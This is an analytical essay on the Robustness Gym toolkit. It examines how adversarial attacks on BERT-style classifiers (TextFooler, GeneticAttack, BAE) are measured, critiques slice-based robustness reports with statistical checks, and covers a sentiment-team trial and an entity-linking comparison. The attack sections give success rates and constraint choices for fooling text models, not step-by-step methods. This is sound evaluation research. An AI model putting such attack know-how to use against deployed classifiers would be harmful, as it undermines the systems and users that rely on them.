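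The researchers then built TFAdjusted, which uses TextFooler's search method with stricter constraints. It requires new words and sentences to be more similar to the originals, using thresholds the team set from human ratings, and it rejects changes that add grammatical errors. The table has its results against BERT.

| Dataset | Success of TextFooler | Success of TFAdjusted | Meaning rating, before and after |
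|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not collected |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not collected |
| IMDB reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 and 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 and 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 and 4.18 |

The 87-point drop on SNLI is an upper limit on how much of TextFooler's success came from invalid texts, because tight thresholds also reject some valid ones. Nobody rated the meaning of the texts for the two NLI datasets. The word-similarity condition accounted for most of the drop. Removing it raised success on SNLI to 69.8%, while removing the grammar check raised it only to 9.0%. A tester could get almost any success rate between the strict result and 69.8% by relaxing the word-similarity threshold.

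Morris and colleagues also compared the search methods of TextFooler and GeneticAttack on short film reviews. Under TextFooler's conditions, TextFooler's search succeeded 91.1% of the time and GeneticAttack's 95.0%. Under the strict conditions, the figures were 10.6% and 12.0%. GeneticAttack's search was more successful in both cases, though it needed more than 40 times as many queries to the model. The higher success originally reported for TextFooler came from its looser conditions. Changing the conditions moved the success rate by about 80 points, compared with 1 to 4 points for changing the search method.

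A Robustness Gym user selects a published attack by name, and its conditions come with it, so two users who select the same attack in the same version get the same conditions. But when a report lists two different attacks side by side, the difference in their results may come almost entirely from their conditions.

Similar results keep appearing for newer attacks. In fact-checking, an attack rewrites a false claim until the system stops rejecting it, and the rewrite is useful only if it still makes the same false claim. *AtomEval* (2026) counted only rewrites that do. Some attacks that had looked very strong then looked much weaker, and different attacks and systems appeared better. The usual similarity and fluency filters didn't reliably find the invalid rewrites.

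### An attack slice belongs to its target

An attack slice tests the attacked model differently from other models. Suppose a tester attacks model f, saves the altered texts as a slice and later scores a second model, h, on the same slice. This is an adaptive test for f, because the search used f's outputs to choose the texts, but a transfer test for h, which measures only whether texts chosen to fool f also fool h.

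The transfer test, which runs h on the slice saved from an attack on f, is easier than the adaptive test, which attacks h directly. Let C(x) be all the versions of x that the attack may use, including x itself, and suppose the search tries every one. Then h passes the adaptive test on x only if it is right on every text in C(x), but it passes the transfer test if it is right on the one text that the search picked for f. So h's accuracy on f's slice can't be lower than its accuracy under its own attack. Real searches skip most of C(x) and can miss a weakness, so this inequality can fail in practice, but it shows that the transfer test is biased toward higher accuracy.

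For example, suppose models f and h are both right on ten original texts, and the attack fools each on eight when it targets that model. Suppose also that half of the texts that fool one model fool the other. On the slice saved from f, f scores 20% and h scores 60%. On the slice saved from h, the scores are reversed. The two models are equally robust, but whichever one the tester attacked to build the slice looks far worse. To interpret the BAE slice in Robustness Gym's SNLI report, a reader would need to know which model the attack targeted.

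A tester can run the attack afresh on each model, which treats the models alike but tests them on different texts. Or the tester can fix one set of texts, which makes it a transfer test for every model. Wang and colleagues did the latter. They attacked BERT and RoBERTa models and kept the texts that also fooled models the attack hadn't targeted. The selected texts transferred strongly to ELECTRA, a model of a different design that wasn't used in the attacks. ELECTRA averaged 93.2 on the ordinary tasks and 41.7 on the attacked ones, where a RoBERTa model of the same size class averaged 50.2.

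A fixed set of this kind is now an evaluation set with labels that people have confirmed, though it may still be biased towards the models used to select it. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions from text and images, also selects examples by transfer, but it evaluates other models that were not used in the selection. For most kinds of altered task, two outside language models must recover the correct answer without seeing it, and a person accepts or rejects every text with altered wording.

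### One container, several meanings

A defender of Robustness Gym could answer that a slice is only a container, so storing all four kinds of test as slices doesn't imply that they are equivalent. The toolkit records how each slice was made, and a reader who knows the four kinds of test can interpret each score accordingly.

The bus-stop example can test this reply. Suppose one table holds four rows: the original pair, the copy without "not", the copy with "jacket" in the premise, and the new pair about umbrellas. The columns are premise, hypothesis and label, and nothing in them distinguishes the two rows with wrong labels from the two with right ones. The toolkit's record of data sources and SliceBuilders helps because it shows that a random-deletion step produced the second row and an attack the third, and that both labels were copied.

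The record doesn't show whether anyone checked the copies, or which model the attack targeted, unless the settings of the SliceBuilder include that information. Goel and colleagues' list of slice builders includes label verification by people, and changes that should alter the expected answer. If a tester added a verification step to the chain, the record would show it. But the step is optional, and the scoring code handles a slice without it in the same way.

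The reply is right about storing slices and running models on them, but it is weaker about comparing the scores. Two models' scores on the same subpopulation or evaluation set are directly comparable to the extent that the labels are correct. Scores on the same transformation are comparable only if e is small relative to the gap between the models, since a model that answers correctly can lose up to e. Scores on a saved attack slice favour the model that the attack didn't target.

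Comparing one model's scores across different kinds of slice is even less reliable. Suppose a developer sees a model's score drop 10 points on misspelled text and 60 points under attack, and decides to work on the attack first. On SNLI, changing only the attack's settings cut TextFooler's success rate from 94.5% to 7.2%, so the larger drop may be due more to those settings than to the model.

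## Testbenches and robustness reports

A developer would see those two drops side by side in a Robustness Report, a table or figure that lists a model's scores on every slice in a TestBench. A tester can also save a TestBench as a file. Unlike the record of SliceBuilders, the file contains the finished texts, including any random changes, so a second team can score its own model on the same examples.

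### Filling a TestBench and numbering its versions

In Goel and colleagues' June 2021 code samples, a tester creates a TestBench with a name and a version number, such as 0.1.0, and adds a list of slices with `add_slices`. The call `search('len')` returns the slices whose names roughly match "len", which helps when a collection has hundreds of slices.

The version numbers follow semantic versioning, a software convention in which programmers raise the first part when a change breaks existing uses, the second when they add a feature without breaking any, and the third for small fixes. In Robustness Gym, `bump_minor` turns 0.1.0 into 0.2.0. Goel and colleagues suggest raising the version after adding a set of slices, but the tester has to remember to do it, or two different collections will have the same number.

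It also matters which part of the version number the tester raises. If a tester adds a fourth slice to a TestBench that has three, the old scores on the first three are still valid, so a minor step is right. If the tester instead corrects wrong labels in one of the slices, its old scores are no longer comparable with new ones, although the slice's name hasn't changed. Goel and colleagues give no rule for distinguishing these cases.

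Newer projects have such rules. Under Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, each of more than 200 tests of AI models has a version such as 2-C. Maintainers raise the number when results may no longer be comparable with earlier ones, and the letter when the way of running the test changes. According to Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks*, each of its leaderboards for AI agents belongs to one version of the dataset. Agents must attempt a task again after a major change to it, while a minor change requires only regrading.

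### How a model gets its scores

In Robustness Gym's documentation, the tester also tells the TestBench its task, such as classifying sentiment as positive or negative. Calling `evaluate(model)` then runs the model on every slice and returns the metrics that the toolkit associates with that task, so two teams that name the same task get the same metrics without having to agree on them. Calling `create_report(model)` turns the scores into a report.

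By version 0.1.3, DevBench users had to supply their own metrics. Goel and colleagues' instructions for that version define accuracy with a one-line function that rounds each label before comparing it with the prediction. The rounding is needed because the example uses sentences from film reviews labelled with fractional scores. A sentence with a score of 0.55 becomes positive. Another team might leave out such near-neutral sentences and also call its result "accuracy".

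A tester can also skip the scoring step, since the `Report` class accepts any table of metrics. This is useful for publishing results from other tools, but it means a report in the standard layout may contain numbers that Robustness Gym didn't compute.

### The Standard Report

For several tasks, the toolkit includes a Standard Report, a fixed set of slices that covers all four kinds of test. In a small web interface, a beginner selects a task, dataset and model (such as natural language inference, SNLI and BERT-Base) and clicks "Generate Report". The output is a PDF or LaTeX figure ready for a paper's appendix.

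A fixed list stops authors from reporting only the rows where their model does well. It also gives them a report they can publish with almost no effort, and Goel and colleagues hoped it would encourage people to report robustness results consistently.

But fixed tests become less informative over time. In the January preprint, Goel and colleagues criticize evaluation that produces a "static artifact" of a model's performance, and they describe the Standard Report as static. They also warn about overfitting to public evaluation sets. The Standard Report carries the same risk, because a developer who knows its rows in advance can keep adjusting a model until the scores improve.

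### The published report for BERT on SNLI

Both versions of the paper include a Standard Report for a BERT-base model trained on SNLI. Its 14 rows are below. E, N and C stand for entailment, neutral and contradiction, and all scores and shares are percentages.

| Slice | Kind of test | Pairs | Accuracy | F1 | True E / N / C | Predicted E / N / C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Evaluation set | 9,840 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 34 / 33 / 33 | 33 / 33 / 34 |
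| Low constituency tree overlap | Subpopulation | 2,100 | 90.2 | 89.7 | 20 / 39 / 41 | 20 / 39 / 41 |
| High constituency tree overlap | Subpopulation | 1,990 | 93.2 | 92.2 | 53 / 24 / 23 | 51 / 24 / 25 |
| Negation in hypothesis | Subpopulation | 109 | 90.8 | 86.0 | 22 / 17 / 61 | 23 / 13 / 64 |
| Negation in premise | Subpopulation | 39 | 79.5 | 79.5 | 31 / 38 / 31 | 38 / 26 / 36 |
| Possessive preposition in hypothesis | Subpopulation | 585 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 39 / 34 / 27 | 36 / 35 / 29 |
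| Quantifier in hypothesis | Subpopulation | 170 | 88.2 | 88.3 | 38 / 34 / 28 | 39 / 34 / 28 |
| Temporal preposition in hypothesis | Subpopulation | 106 | 87.7 | 86.0 | 13 / 61 / 25 | 13 / 61 / 25 |
| Low lexical overlap | Subpopulation | 2,040 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 20 / 33 / 47 | 20 / 33 / 46 |
| High lexical overlap | Subpopulation | 1,980 | 92.7 | 91.9 | 52 / 29 / 19 | 51 / 30 / 20 |
| Easy Data Augmentation | Transformation | 9,840 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 34 / 33 / 33 | 28 / 36 / 36 |
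| Keyboard errors | Transformation | 9,140 | 65.8 | 65.4 | 34 / 33 / 33 | 24 / 33 / 44 |
| Synonym substitution | Transformation | 9,840 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 34 / 33 / 33 | 24 / 36 / 40 |
| BAE | Attack | 2,920 | 80.3 | 78.4 | 13 / 58 / 29 | 12 / 48 / 40 |

Lexical overlap measures how much of their wording the two sentences share. Constituency tree overlap compares their grammatical structure, using diagrams that group words into phrases.

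When the figure's text is copied out of the PDF, the row labels come out in the opposite order to the numbers, so I reversed them here. The class shares confirm this pairing for the subpopulations. With it, 61% of the hypotheses containing a negation are contradictions and about half of the pairs with high lexical overlap are entailments, both of which make sense. In the copied order, only 20% of the high-overlap pairs would be entailments. The three transformations have identical true shares, so this check doesn't work for them. I assumed the same reversal there, which doesn't affect the keyboard row because it is in the middle either way.

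Neither paper states which part of SNLI the report uses, but the size of the full set, listed as 9,840, suggests the tuning pairs. Without the pairs that have no agreed label, SNLI has 9,842 pairs for tuning and 9,824 for testing, and only 9,842 rounds to 9,840. If the report uses the tuning pairs, and whoever trained this BERT model also used them to decide when to stop training, 90.9% slightly overstates the model's performance.

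The Standard Report is supposed to cover all four kinds of test, but its only evaluation set is the full benchmark set, whose row gives the ordinary benchmark score. Goel and colleagues name suitable outside datasets in the same paper, including MNLI, but none of them is in the report, so it has no test on independently collected text.

### What the columns add to accuracy

Goel and colleagues don't specify how they average F1 over the three labels, but the figures fit macro-F1, the plain average of the labels' F1 scores. For the 109 pairs with negation in the hypothesis, the printed percentages are consistent with 24 entailments, 19 neutral pairs and 66 contradictions, of which the model gets 22, 12 and 65 right. Its accuracy is then 99 of 109, or 90.8%. The model predicts "neutral" 14 times, so F1 for that label is 2 × 12 / (19 + 14), or 0.73. The other two labels come to 0.90 and 0.96,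 and the average of the three is 0.86, as in the report. The accuracy doesn't show that the model misses 7 of the 19 neutral pairs.

The share of predictions for each label can reveal a bias towards one of them. On text with keyboard errors, the model predicts "contradiction" for 44% of the pairs, although only 33% have that label. Goel and colleagues note this and conclude that the model is vulnerable to typing mistakes.

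Matching shares don't mean the answers are right, though. On the pairs with low constituency tree overlap, the model gets 9.8% wrong, but its mistakes cancel out, so the true and predicted shares are identical.

The size column helps readers notice missing examples. The keyboard slice has about 700 fewer pairs than the full set, and neither paper explains why. The model's accuracy on the slice is 65.8%. It would have been 68.2% if the model had got all the missing pairs right and 61.1% if it had got them all wrong, so the conclusion about typing mistakes holds either way.

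### The row with 39 pairs

The model's lowest score among the subpopulations is 79.5% (31 of 39 pairs), for pairs with a negation in the premise. The slice is small because SNLI's premises are photo captions, which rarely mention what is absent.

A Wilson interval gives the range of true accuracies that are reasonably compatible with such a result. For a share p of n examples, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

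where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 31/39 and n = 39, the interval runs from about 64% to 89%. The model's overall accuracy of 90.9% is just outside it, so this row seems to show a real weakness, though its size could be anywhere from 2 to 26 points.

But the row stands out because it is the lowest of nine. A model whose true accuracy on such pairs was 90.9% would get 31 or fewer right about 2% of the time. Across nine independent slices, the chance of at least one result this low would be about 18%, though that figure is rough because these slices overlap. A standard correction divides the permitted 5% error rate by nine, which widens the interval to between 58% and 92%, a range that includes the overall accuracy.

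Negation is a known difficulty in NLI, as Goel and colleagues note, so a tester who had set out to check only premises with negations could fairly use the uncorrected interval. But the same expectation would apply to negation in the hypothesis, where the model scored 90.8%, almost exactly its overall accuracy. The sensible next step is to collect more premises with negations. Around 700 pairs would be enough to measure an accuracy near 80% to within 3 points.

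One subpopulation score is still clearly above the overall score after the correction. On pairs with high constituency tree overlap, the model scored 93.2%, and the wider interval is 91.5% to 94.6%. For high lexical overlap, the lower end of the interval is 90.9%, right at the overall score.

The model does about two points better when the sentences have similar structure. Researchers worry that NLI models treat overlap as a sign of entailment, but this result doesn't show whether BERT does, because just over half of the pairs in the slice are entailments and the shortcut would often give the right answer. The other 47%, about 935 pairs, are the informative ones, because their sentences have similar structure but their label is neutral or contradiction. A tester could select them by chaining two SliceBuilders.

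### The BAE row

The BAE slice has 2,920 pairs, about 30% of the full set. Of these, 58% are neutral and only 13% are entailments, while the full set is split almost evenly. Neither paper explains how the pairs were chosen or names the model that the attack targeted.

The slice is not a random 30% of the pairs, because a random sample would have shares close to a third each. It also cannot consist of successful attacks on the BERT model in the report, because that model would then score 0% on it, and it scores 80.3%.

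File names in TextAttack's code indicate that it sorts results into successful, failed, skipped and "maximized" attacks. A slice containing only the successful attacks on some other model would fit the report. It would be smaller than the full set, its labels could be unbalanced if neutral pairs were easier to flip, and BERT would classify many of its texts correctly. This is a guess, but if it's correct, the row measures how well attacks that fooled an unnamed model carry over to BERT.

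The selection also makes the 90.9% on the full set a poor baseline for this row. The model gets about 895 of the original 9,840 pairs wrong. Assuming that each attacked text comes from a different original, the 2,920 originals could include all of those errors or none, so the model's accuracy on them before the attack could be anywhere from 69% to 100%. The attack may therefore have lowered accuracy on these pairs by about 20 points, or not at all. Measuring the drop would require the model's score on the unaltered versions of the same pairs.

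### Comparing two models on one row

Suppose a team develops a second model and wants to know whether it handles negated premises better. The team needs the same 39 pairs, correct labels, the same metric and enough examples to distinguish a real difference from chance. A shared TestBench provides the same pairs and, at least in the earlier version, the same metric. The team runs `create_report` once for each model and compares the two rows.

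The subpopulations and the full set use SNLI's own labels. Transformed examples keep the labels of the originals, so a model can lose points for a correct prediction if the transformation changed the right answer. The BAE row favours whichever model the attack did not target.

The main difficulty with small rows is that they have few examples. If the new model got 35 of the 39 pairs right, it would lead by 10 points, 89.7% to 79.5%. The strongest evidence for it would be that it fixed four of the old model's mistakes and made no new ones. But if the models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and all four would favor the same model with a probability of 12.5%. To bring that probability below 5%, the new model would have to fix six mistakes and make no new ones, for a score of 37 out of 39.

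A test like this requires knowing which pairs each model got right. The published report has only averages, but the team can keep the predictions, as in the instructions for version 0.1.3. The toolkit therefore supports a sound comparison of two models on one row, as long as the slice is large enough and isn't an attack on one of the models.

### Comparing rows for one model

A developer deciding what to fix would compare rows within a single report. The model is the same in every row but the examples change, so the developer needs to know that the altered property caused the drop in performance and that the tests were about equally severe.

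The synonym and Easy Data Augmentation rows meet part of the first condition, because they appear to contain every pair in the full set. The drops of 15.5 and 8.6 points are far too large to be due to chance with 9,840 pairs, but wrong labels may explain some of them. In all three transformation rows, the model predicts "entailment" less often than it appears in the labels. Careless changes to a sentence destroy an entailment more often than they create one, so some of those predictions may be correct for the altered text. The report has no information about label checks.

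Severity is a bigger obstacle. Synonym replacement is one of the four operations in Easy Data Augmentation, yet synonym substitution alone did almost twice as much damage. This is probably because it changed more words per sentence, but the report doesn't include the number of words changed or whether the tester altered the premise, the hypothesis or both. Similarly, the 25-point drop from keyboard errors is evidence that typing mistakes hurt this model, but not that they would hurt it more than synonyms in real use, since the tester chose how many errors to insert.

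The subpopulation rows have a similar problem. The four overlap slices each contain about a fifth of the pairs, which suggests that their cutoffs are percentiles, and their class shares differ widely. A gap between two of these rows may therefore come from the overlap or from the mix of labels.

Within one report, the reliable comparison is between a model's scores on a transformed slice and its scores on the same pairs before the transformation. Ranking the model's weaknesses by bar height is unsound, although the layout encourages it.

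### Comparing reports from different papers

Two published reports are comparable only if both teams used the same version of the TestBench, with the same stored texts, and computed the metrics in the same way. The caption that Robustness Gym generated for the SNLI report includes the model name, the dataset and citations for the tests, but not the TestBench's version number.

Two reports from another tool, posted on Hugging Face by giskard-bot, show how this goes wrong. Both are titled *Report for textattack/bert-base-uncased-SST-2* and test the same BERT sentiment model by adding typing errors. In the first, which used validation data, 12.5% of 800 predictions changed. In the second, which used training data, 14.3% of 1,000 changed. The gap is small enough to be chance, so the reports broadly agree, but a reader who missed the change of data might think the model had got worse.

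Neither figure can be compared with the 65.8% for keyboard errors in the SNLI report, even apart from the difference in task, because the scanner counts changed predictions and Robustness Gym counts correct ones. Tran's word swaps showed that predictions can change while accuracy barely does.

The fixed slices of the Standard Report are not enough to make two reports fully comparable. If two teams generate the random changes separately but use identical settings and nearly 10,000 pairs, the same model's two scores should rarely differ by more than about a point. A different number of altered words per sentence could move the score by much more. Authors who want comparable reports therefore need to publish the saved TestBench, or at least its version and every setting behind its slices. For an attack row, they also need to share the attacked texts and name the target model.

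## Choosing what to test, and a three-hour trial with a sentiment team

A team that can build almost any slice still has to decide which ones to build. In the January 2021 preprint, Goel and colleagues make this decision the first step of a loop called Contemplate, Create and Consolidate. The tester decides what to test, builds the slices, and collects the slices and findings in a TestBench and a report. The findings inform the next decision. Goel and colleagues want the loop to continue as long as a model is in use, because a team may have to reconsider the model whenever it learns of a new weakness.

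### Four things to weigh before choosing

The software handles the second and third steps. For the first, the preprint gives advice based on the task, the goal, the available resources and the tests already run.

For a well-studied task, earlier research and public datasets are good places to start looking for tests. The form of the task also rules out some tests. A slice based on word overlap needs two texts to compare, so it works for a premise and a hypothesis but not for a single film review.

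The preprint lists three goals for testing. To test generalization, a tester can use data from outside the training source or paraphrase existing examples. To look for bias, a tester can use a ready-made dataset if one exists, or else select the texts that mention a particular group or write a transformation that changes which group is mentioned. For security, as when a spammer tries to get past an email filter, the preprint recommends adversarial attacks.

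Resources include computing power, data, labour and expertise. A team with 10,000 reviews can run the model once on each review and reuse the predictions for any number of subpopulations. Every transformation adds another 10,000 runs, and an attack that tries 50 changes per review needs about 500,000. Goel and colleagues therefore advise teams without graphics processors to prefer subpopulations and avoid attacks. A team whose data are confidential or scarce can alter the examples it has, and a team with few people can use standard transformations instead of writing new test sets.

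The authors suggest four orderings for deciding what should follow earlier tests:

- Easy to hard: start with simple changes such as synonyms, and move on to attacks or difficult datasets if the model copes.
- Coarse to fine: compare long and short inputs first, and later check something as narrow as questions about the Beatles.
- Explore to exploit: scan many slices for weaknesses, then study the weak ones closely.
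- Generic to targeted: begin with tests that everyone uses, then design some for the model's intended job.

They also recommend rerunning old tests after each change to the model, as programmers do with software, to check that nothing has got worse.

A team with one week and no GPUs should start with subpopulations. But Goel and colleagues also warn that writing the rules for subpopulations can be slow, and they suggest standard transformations for teams short of labour, so a team short of both computing power and people gets conflicting advice. Security testers face a similar conflict, because their goal calls for attacks but the easy-to-hard ordering leaves attacks until late. Goel and colleagues don't rank the variables. They say there is no "silver bullet" and that they want to start research on the question.

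The toolkit doesn't make testers follow this advice. Robustness Gym's documentation describes a six-step workflow, but none of the steps is about choosing tests, and the web interface has no prompt for a goal or a budget. Goel and colleagues planned a version that would let users pick slices to suit their needs, but in June 2021 they still described it as future work. The preprint imagines a beginner who doesn't know which slices to choose. This user needs the guidance most, but runs the Standard Report without it.

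### The session

To test the loop in practice, the researchers spent three hours online with one member of the team behind Salesforce's Einstein sentiment system. The preprint links to the company's community sentiment product, which labels text as positive, negative or neutral. Salesforce's developer documentation, *Community Sentiment Model*, says the model was built from snippets of one or two sentences like those in online communities and review forums. Most of the researchers also worked at Salesforce, and the user was assessing a product made by colleagues.

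In a questionnaire before the session, the user said the team mainly tested its system on a private validation set that included some data unlike the training data, and that its main concern was bias involving identity groups. The user rated their desire for more thorough robustness tests 4 out of 5, and their agreement that a library for such tests would help 5 out of 5.

The session took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the researchers found it difficult to guide the user remotely. One of them shared a screen and ran every experiment on a MacBook Pro with no graphics processor. The researchers had the team's evaluation data but no direct access to the model, so they sent examples to the user, who returned the predictions.

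| What they wanted to know | What they tested | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system do worse on texts with identity words? | Subpopulations for nine such words | No loss compared with the average |
| Does it do worse on some topics? | Subpopulations with topic-specific words | Losses of up to 18% |
| Can it handle noisy input? | Four transformations that imitate typing errors or paraphrase the text | A loss of 6% |
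| Can it handle data from elsewhere? | One open-source sentiment dataset | A loss of 5% |

Robustness Gym counts 172 subpopulations and reports that performance "degraded significantly" on 12 of them. VentureBeat put the number of weak slices at 16, probably by adding the four transformations. At the end of the trial, the researchers put the slices into a TestBench and generated a report for the team. They couldn't retrain the model, so they recommended adding altered texts to its training data.

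### What the four results mean

The largest loss is hard to interpret because the preprint doesn't name the metric or specify whether 18% means percentage points or a share of the original score. If a system is right on 85% of texts, losing 18 points would leave 67%, while losing 18% of its score would leave about 70%. The abstract gives the loss as "18%+" and the body as "up to 18%", which are consistent only if the largest loss is exactly 18%.

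The result on identity words is reassuring about accuracy but less informative about bias. Suppose the system is right on 90 of 100 posts that mention each of two groups. All ten errors for the first group are favourable posts labelled negative, and all ten for the second are unfavourable posts labelled positive. The accuracies are equal, yet the system is harsher on posts about the first group. A tester could look for this by swapping the identity words and checking whether the predictions change. Robustness Gym includes this kind of transformation in its advice but doesn't report trying it with the team. The team had also already examined its model's sensitivity to race, gender, religion and ethnicity, so this was where the test was least likely to find something new. A slice for one word may also be too small to rule out a loss of several points, as with the 39 negated premises in the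 SNLI report.

The losses on noisy and outside data are plausible in size, but their causes are uncertain. A paraphrase can change how favourable a sentence is, and Robustness Gym mentions no check that the labels still fit the altered texts. The preprint doesn't name the outside dataset. If that dataset had only positive and negative labels, a system with a neutral class would lose points whenever it answered "neutral", even where a careful reader might agree.

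### Twelve weak slices out of 172

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large, usually at most 5% of the time. Goel and colleagues describe no significance test for the trial and give no slice sizes. If they had tested each of the 172 subpopulations at the 5% level, and the system were equally good on all of them, an average of 172 × 0.05 = 8.6 would still have looked significantly worse.

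Twelve is not far above 8.6. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least 12 false alarms would be

P(X ≥ 12) = Σ C(172, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(172 − k), summed from k = 12 to 172,

where C(172, k) is the number of ways to pick k subpopulations from 172. This comes to about 15%. A system with no weak topics at all could therefore produce the published count fairly easily.

The 12 weaknesses may still be real, because the calculation depends on assumptions that readers can't check from the preprint. One is that the whole 5% applies to losses. Many standard tests divide it equally between losses and gains, which would give only 4.3 false losses on average. The probability of 12 or more would then be below 0.2%, and most of the 12 would probably be real.

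The slices are also probably not independent, since a post that complains about both a delivery and a refund belongs in two topic slices, and one wrong prediction lowers the score on both. Overlap leaves the average at 8.6 but makes unusually high and low counts more common, so 12 would be less surprising than the formula implies.

The paper may also have used "significantly" to mean "considerably", with no test run. In that case, the size of the slices matters most. Suppose a system is right on 85% of texts whatever the topic. On a slice of 20 texts, its score would fall by 18 points or more about 2% of the time by chance, so 172 slices of that size would include about four such falls. On slices of 100 texts, a fall that large would practically never happen by chance. The paper doesn't give the slice sizes, so the 18% loss could be the trial's most solid finding or an accident.

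The team could have checked whether the 12 topics were real problems by collecting new texts on them and testing again. If all 12 were false alarms, fewer than one on average would be flagged again at the 5% level. The explore-to-exploit ordering suits this approach, but Goel and colleagues don't say that the second stage needs fresh data. Without it, a tester who scans many slices and then studies the worst ones will spend some of that time explaining poor results that are due to chance.

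### Ratings from someone who watched

After the session, the user rated Robustness Gym 5 out of 5 for both ease of use and likelihood of adoption. The ease-of-use rating is weak evidence because the user never operated the toolkit and could only judge how easy it looked when one of its makers did. Someone working alone in early 2021 would have had to install the software, learn its classes and deal with the early bugs.

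The adoption rating is at least about the user's own plans, but it comes from one person answering colleagues at the end of a friendly three-hour session. Neither 2021 paper reports whether the team later used the toolkit.

The appendix also has usefulness ratings for each kind of test: 5 for subpopulations and adversarial attacks, 4 for transformations and 3 for evaluation sets. The rating for attacks is odd because the account of the session doesn't include any attacks and, according to the preprint's introduction, the slices covered three of the four kinds of test. An attack would also have been awkward to run, since each of its many queries would have had to go through the user.

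According to the appendix, the team was also happy that one tool let them probe for weaknesses with attacks and then fix them with altered training data. But the authors report that they did no retraining. The user may have been rating features that the authors described or demonstrated, or may have thought of the typing errors as attacks. Either way, the 5 for attacks is a rating of the idea, since the trial is not known to have tested any.

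### Speed and breadth

The trial is better evidence that a skilled user can test a model in many ways quickly. In three hours, on a laptop and without direct access to the model, one author scored a commercial system on 177 slices of three kinds. The team, which had relied mostly on one private validation set, received a single report with results on topics, typing errors, paraphrases and outside data.

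The session took less work than the number of slices suggests, though. A list of topic words produces a subpopulation for each word, and all 172 subpopulations could share one set of predictions. Each transformation needed another set, as did the outside dataset. That made about six sets in total, which is why a laptop and a go-between were enough.

Unlike the CheckList user study, the trial had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the speed was due to the toolkit. A programmer with the predictions in a table could have filtered them by word in a few lines of code and generated the typing errors directly with nlpaug. Robustness Gym probably saved the most time on combining the results and producing the report.

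The user's knowledge of the product also guided the choice of tests. The authors turned to topics after a discussion with the user, who then pointed out the kinds of noise the team wanted to know more about. The authors intended the Contemplate step to work this way, although here it took place in a conversation between two people who knew what to ask. Outsiders can't repeat the exercise because the evaluation data are private and the preprint doesn't list the topics or the slices. Salesforce has since told customers of Einstein Language, the service that includes its sentiment tools, to move to another solution before their subscriptions expire.

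## Commercial and academic entity-linking systems compared

After the sentiment trial, Goel and colleagues compared three commercial services with three academic systems on named entity linking, the task of finding the names in a text and matching each one to an encyclopedia entry, in this case a Wikipedia article. They used public data and systems that anyone could download or pay to use.

In the sentence "She drove a Lincoln to Lincoln", a program for named entity recognition, a simpler task than entity linking, only has to find the two names and perhaps mark them as a company and a place. An entity linker must also connect the first Lincoln to the article on the car maker and the second to the article on the city in Nebraska.

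The January 2021 preprint contains a short version of the study. In June, Goel, Orr and colleagues (2021) published a longer version, *Goodwill Hunting*, in the NAACL industry track. It includes a Robustness Report for each of the two datasets and describes an attempt to repair the best system.

### How the systems choose a link

Linkers usually find the names in a text, list candidate articles for each, and then choose among them. *REL* (2020), by van Hulst, Hasibi and colleagues, describes an academic system that does this. REL lists up to seven candidates per name, four that the name most often refers to in existing links and three that best fit the surrounding words. It then looks for links that fit both their contexts and the other links in the document.

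In the paper's sample output, the input is the result of a basketball match in which Red Star of Yugoslavia beat Dinamo of Russia. REL links Red Star to the right basketball club with a confidence of 0.36, but wrongly links Dinamo to a football club in Bucharest with a confidence of 0.70.

Orr, Leszczynski and colleagues (2020) built Bootleg to link rare entities. A linker that memorizes the words around an entity learns little from five examples, so Bootleg also learns from types and relations. In "He ordered a Manhattan", the verb suggests a drink, even if that cocktail rarely appears in the training data. During training, Bootleg sometimes hides the information it has learned about an individual entity, more often for rare ones, which forces it to rely on the general clues.

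The third academic system, WAT, extends the TagMe linker. Goel and colleagues also included a baseline, POP, that ignores context and picks the most popular candidate from Bootleg's lists.

Google and Microsoft sell services that link names to Wikipedia articles. Amazon's Comprehend only recognized names, so Robustness Gym added a "simple string matching heuristic" to turn its output into links. A rule that looks only at the name would link two different Lincolns to the same article, getting at least one wrong. The Amazon row therefore shows the performance of Amazon's recognizer combined with a rule that Amazon didn't write.

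### The two datasets

The first dataset contains 100,000 names in 37,492 sentences from a November 2019 copy of Wikipedia. The correct answers are the links Wikipedia's editors put in the text. Editors leave many names unlinked (Orr and colleagues estimate 68%), so a perfect linker could have a precision of only about 32%. Goel and colleagues therefore measured recall, the share of the editors' links that a system reproduces. Recall doesn't penalize a system for adding wrong links, so it favours systems that link freely.

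The Robustness Report includes only 49,500 names. The missing half may be names with a single candidate, which Orr and colleagues removed from their own Wikipedia tests because any model gets them right.

The report groups the names by how often the correct entity occurs in Wikipedia. Orr and colleagues call an entity "head" if it occurs more than 1,000 times in the training data, "torso" if 11 to 1,000 times, and "tail" if 10 times or fewer. Goel and colleagues add "toes", the part of the tail that is almost never seen. Within each group, they also select names that some clue should help identify, such as a related entity in the same sentence, and names whose most popular candidate is wrong.

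The second dataset, AIDA test-b, consists of 231 news articles from the 1990s. Its labels cover most names, so Goel and colleagues could use macro-F1. The slice scores are consistent with an average over sentences, where a sentence with one name counts as much as a sentence with ten. In the SNLI report, "macro" meant an average over labels. The researchers left REL out of this test because its developers had trained it on AIDA's training articles.

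### Wikipedia results

The table gives recall in percent. The "unpopular" column combines the head, torso and tail slices of names whose most popular candidate is wrong, weighted by slice size.

| System | All | Head | Torso | Tail | Toes | Unpopular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon with string matching | 49.9 | 64.9 | 44.4 | 33.8 | 25.0 | 24 |
| Google | 49.2 | 73.3 | 40.4 | 21.6 | 15.6 | 22 |
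| Microsoft | 66.8 | 73.2 | 65.1 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 45 |
| Bootleg | 78.7 | 85.1 | 77.2 | 65.2 | 66.4 | 62 |
| REL | 51.2 | 71.6 | 44.3 | 23.6 | 18.0 | 24 |
| WAT | 69.2 | 83.2 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 36.7 | 43 |
| Number of names | 49,500 | 15,500 | 30,000 | 4,040 | 128 | 4,609 |

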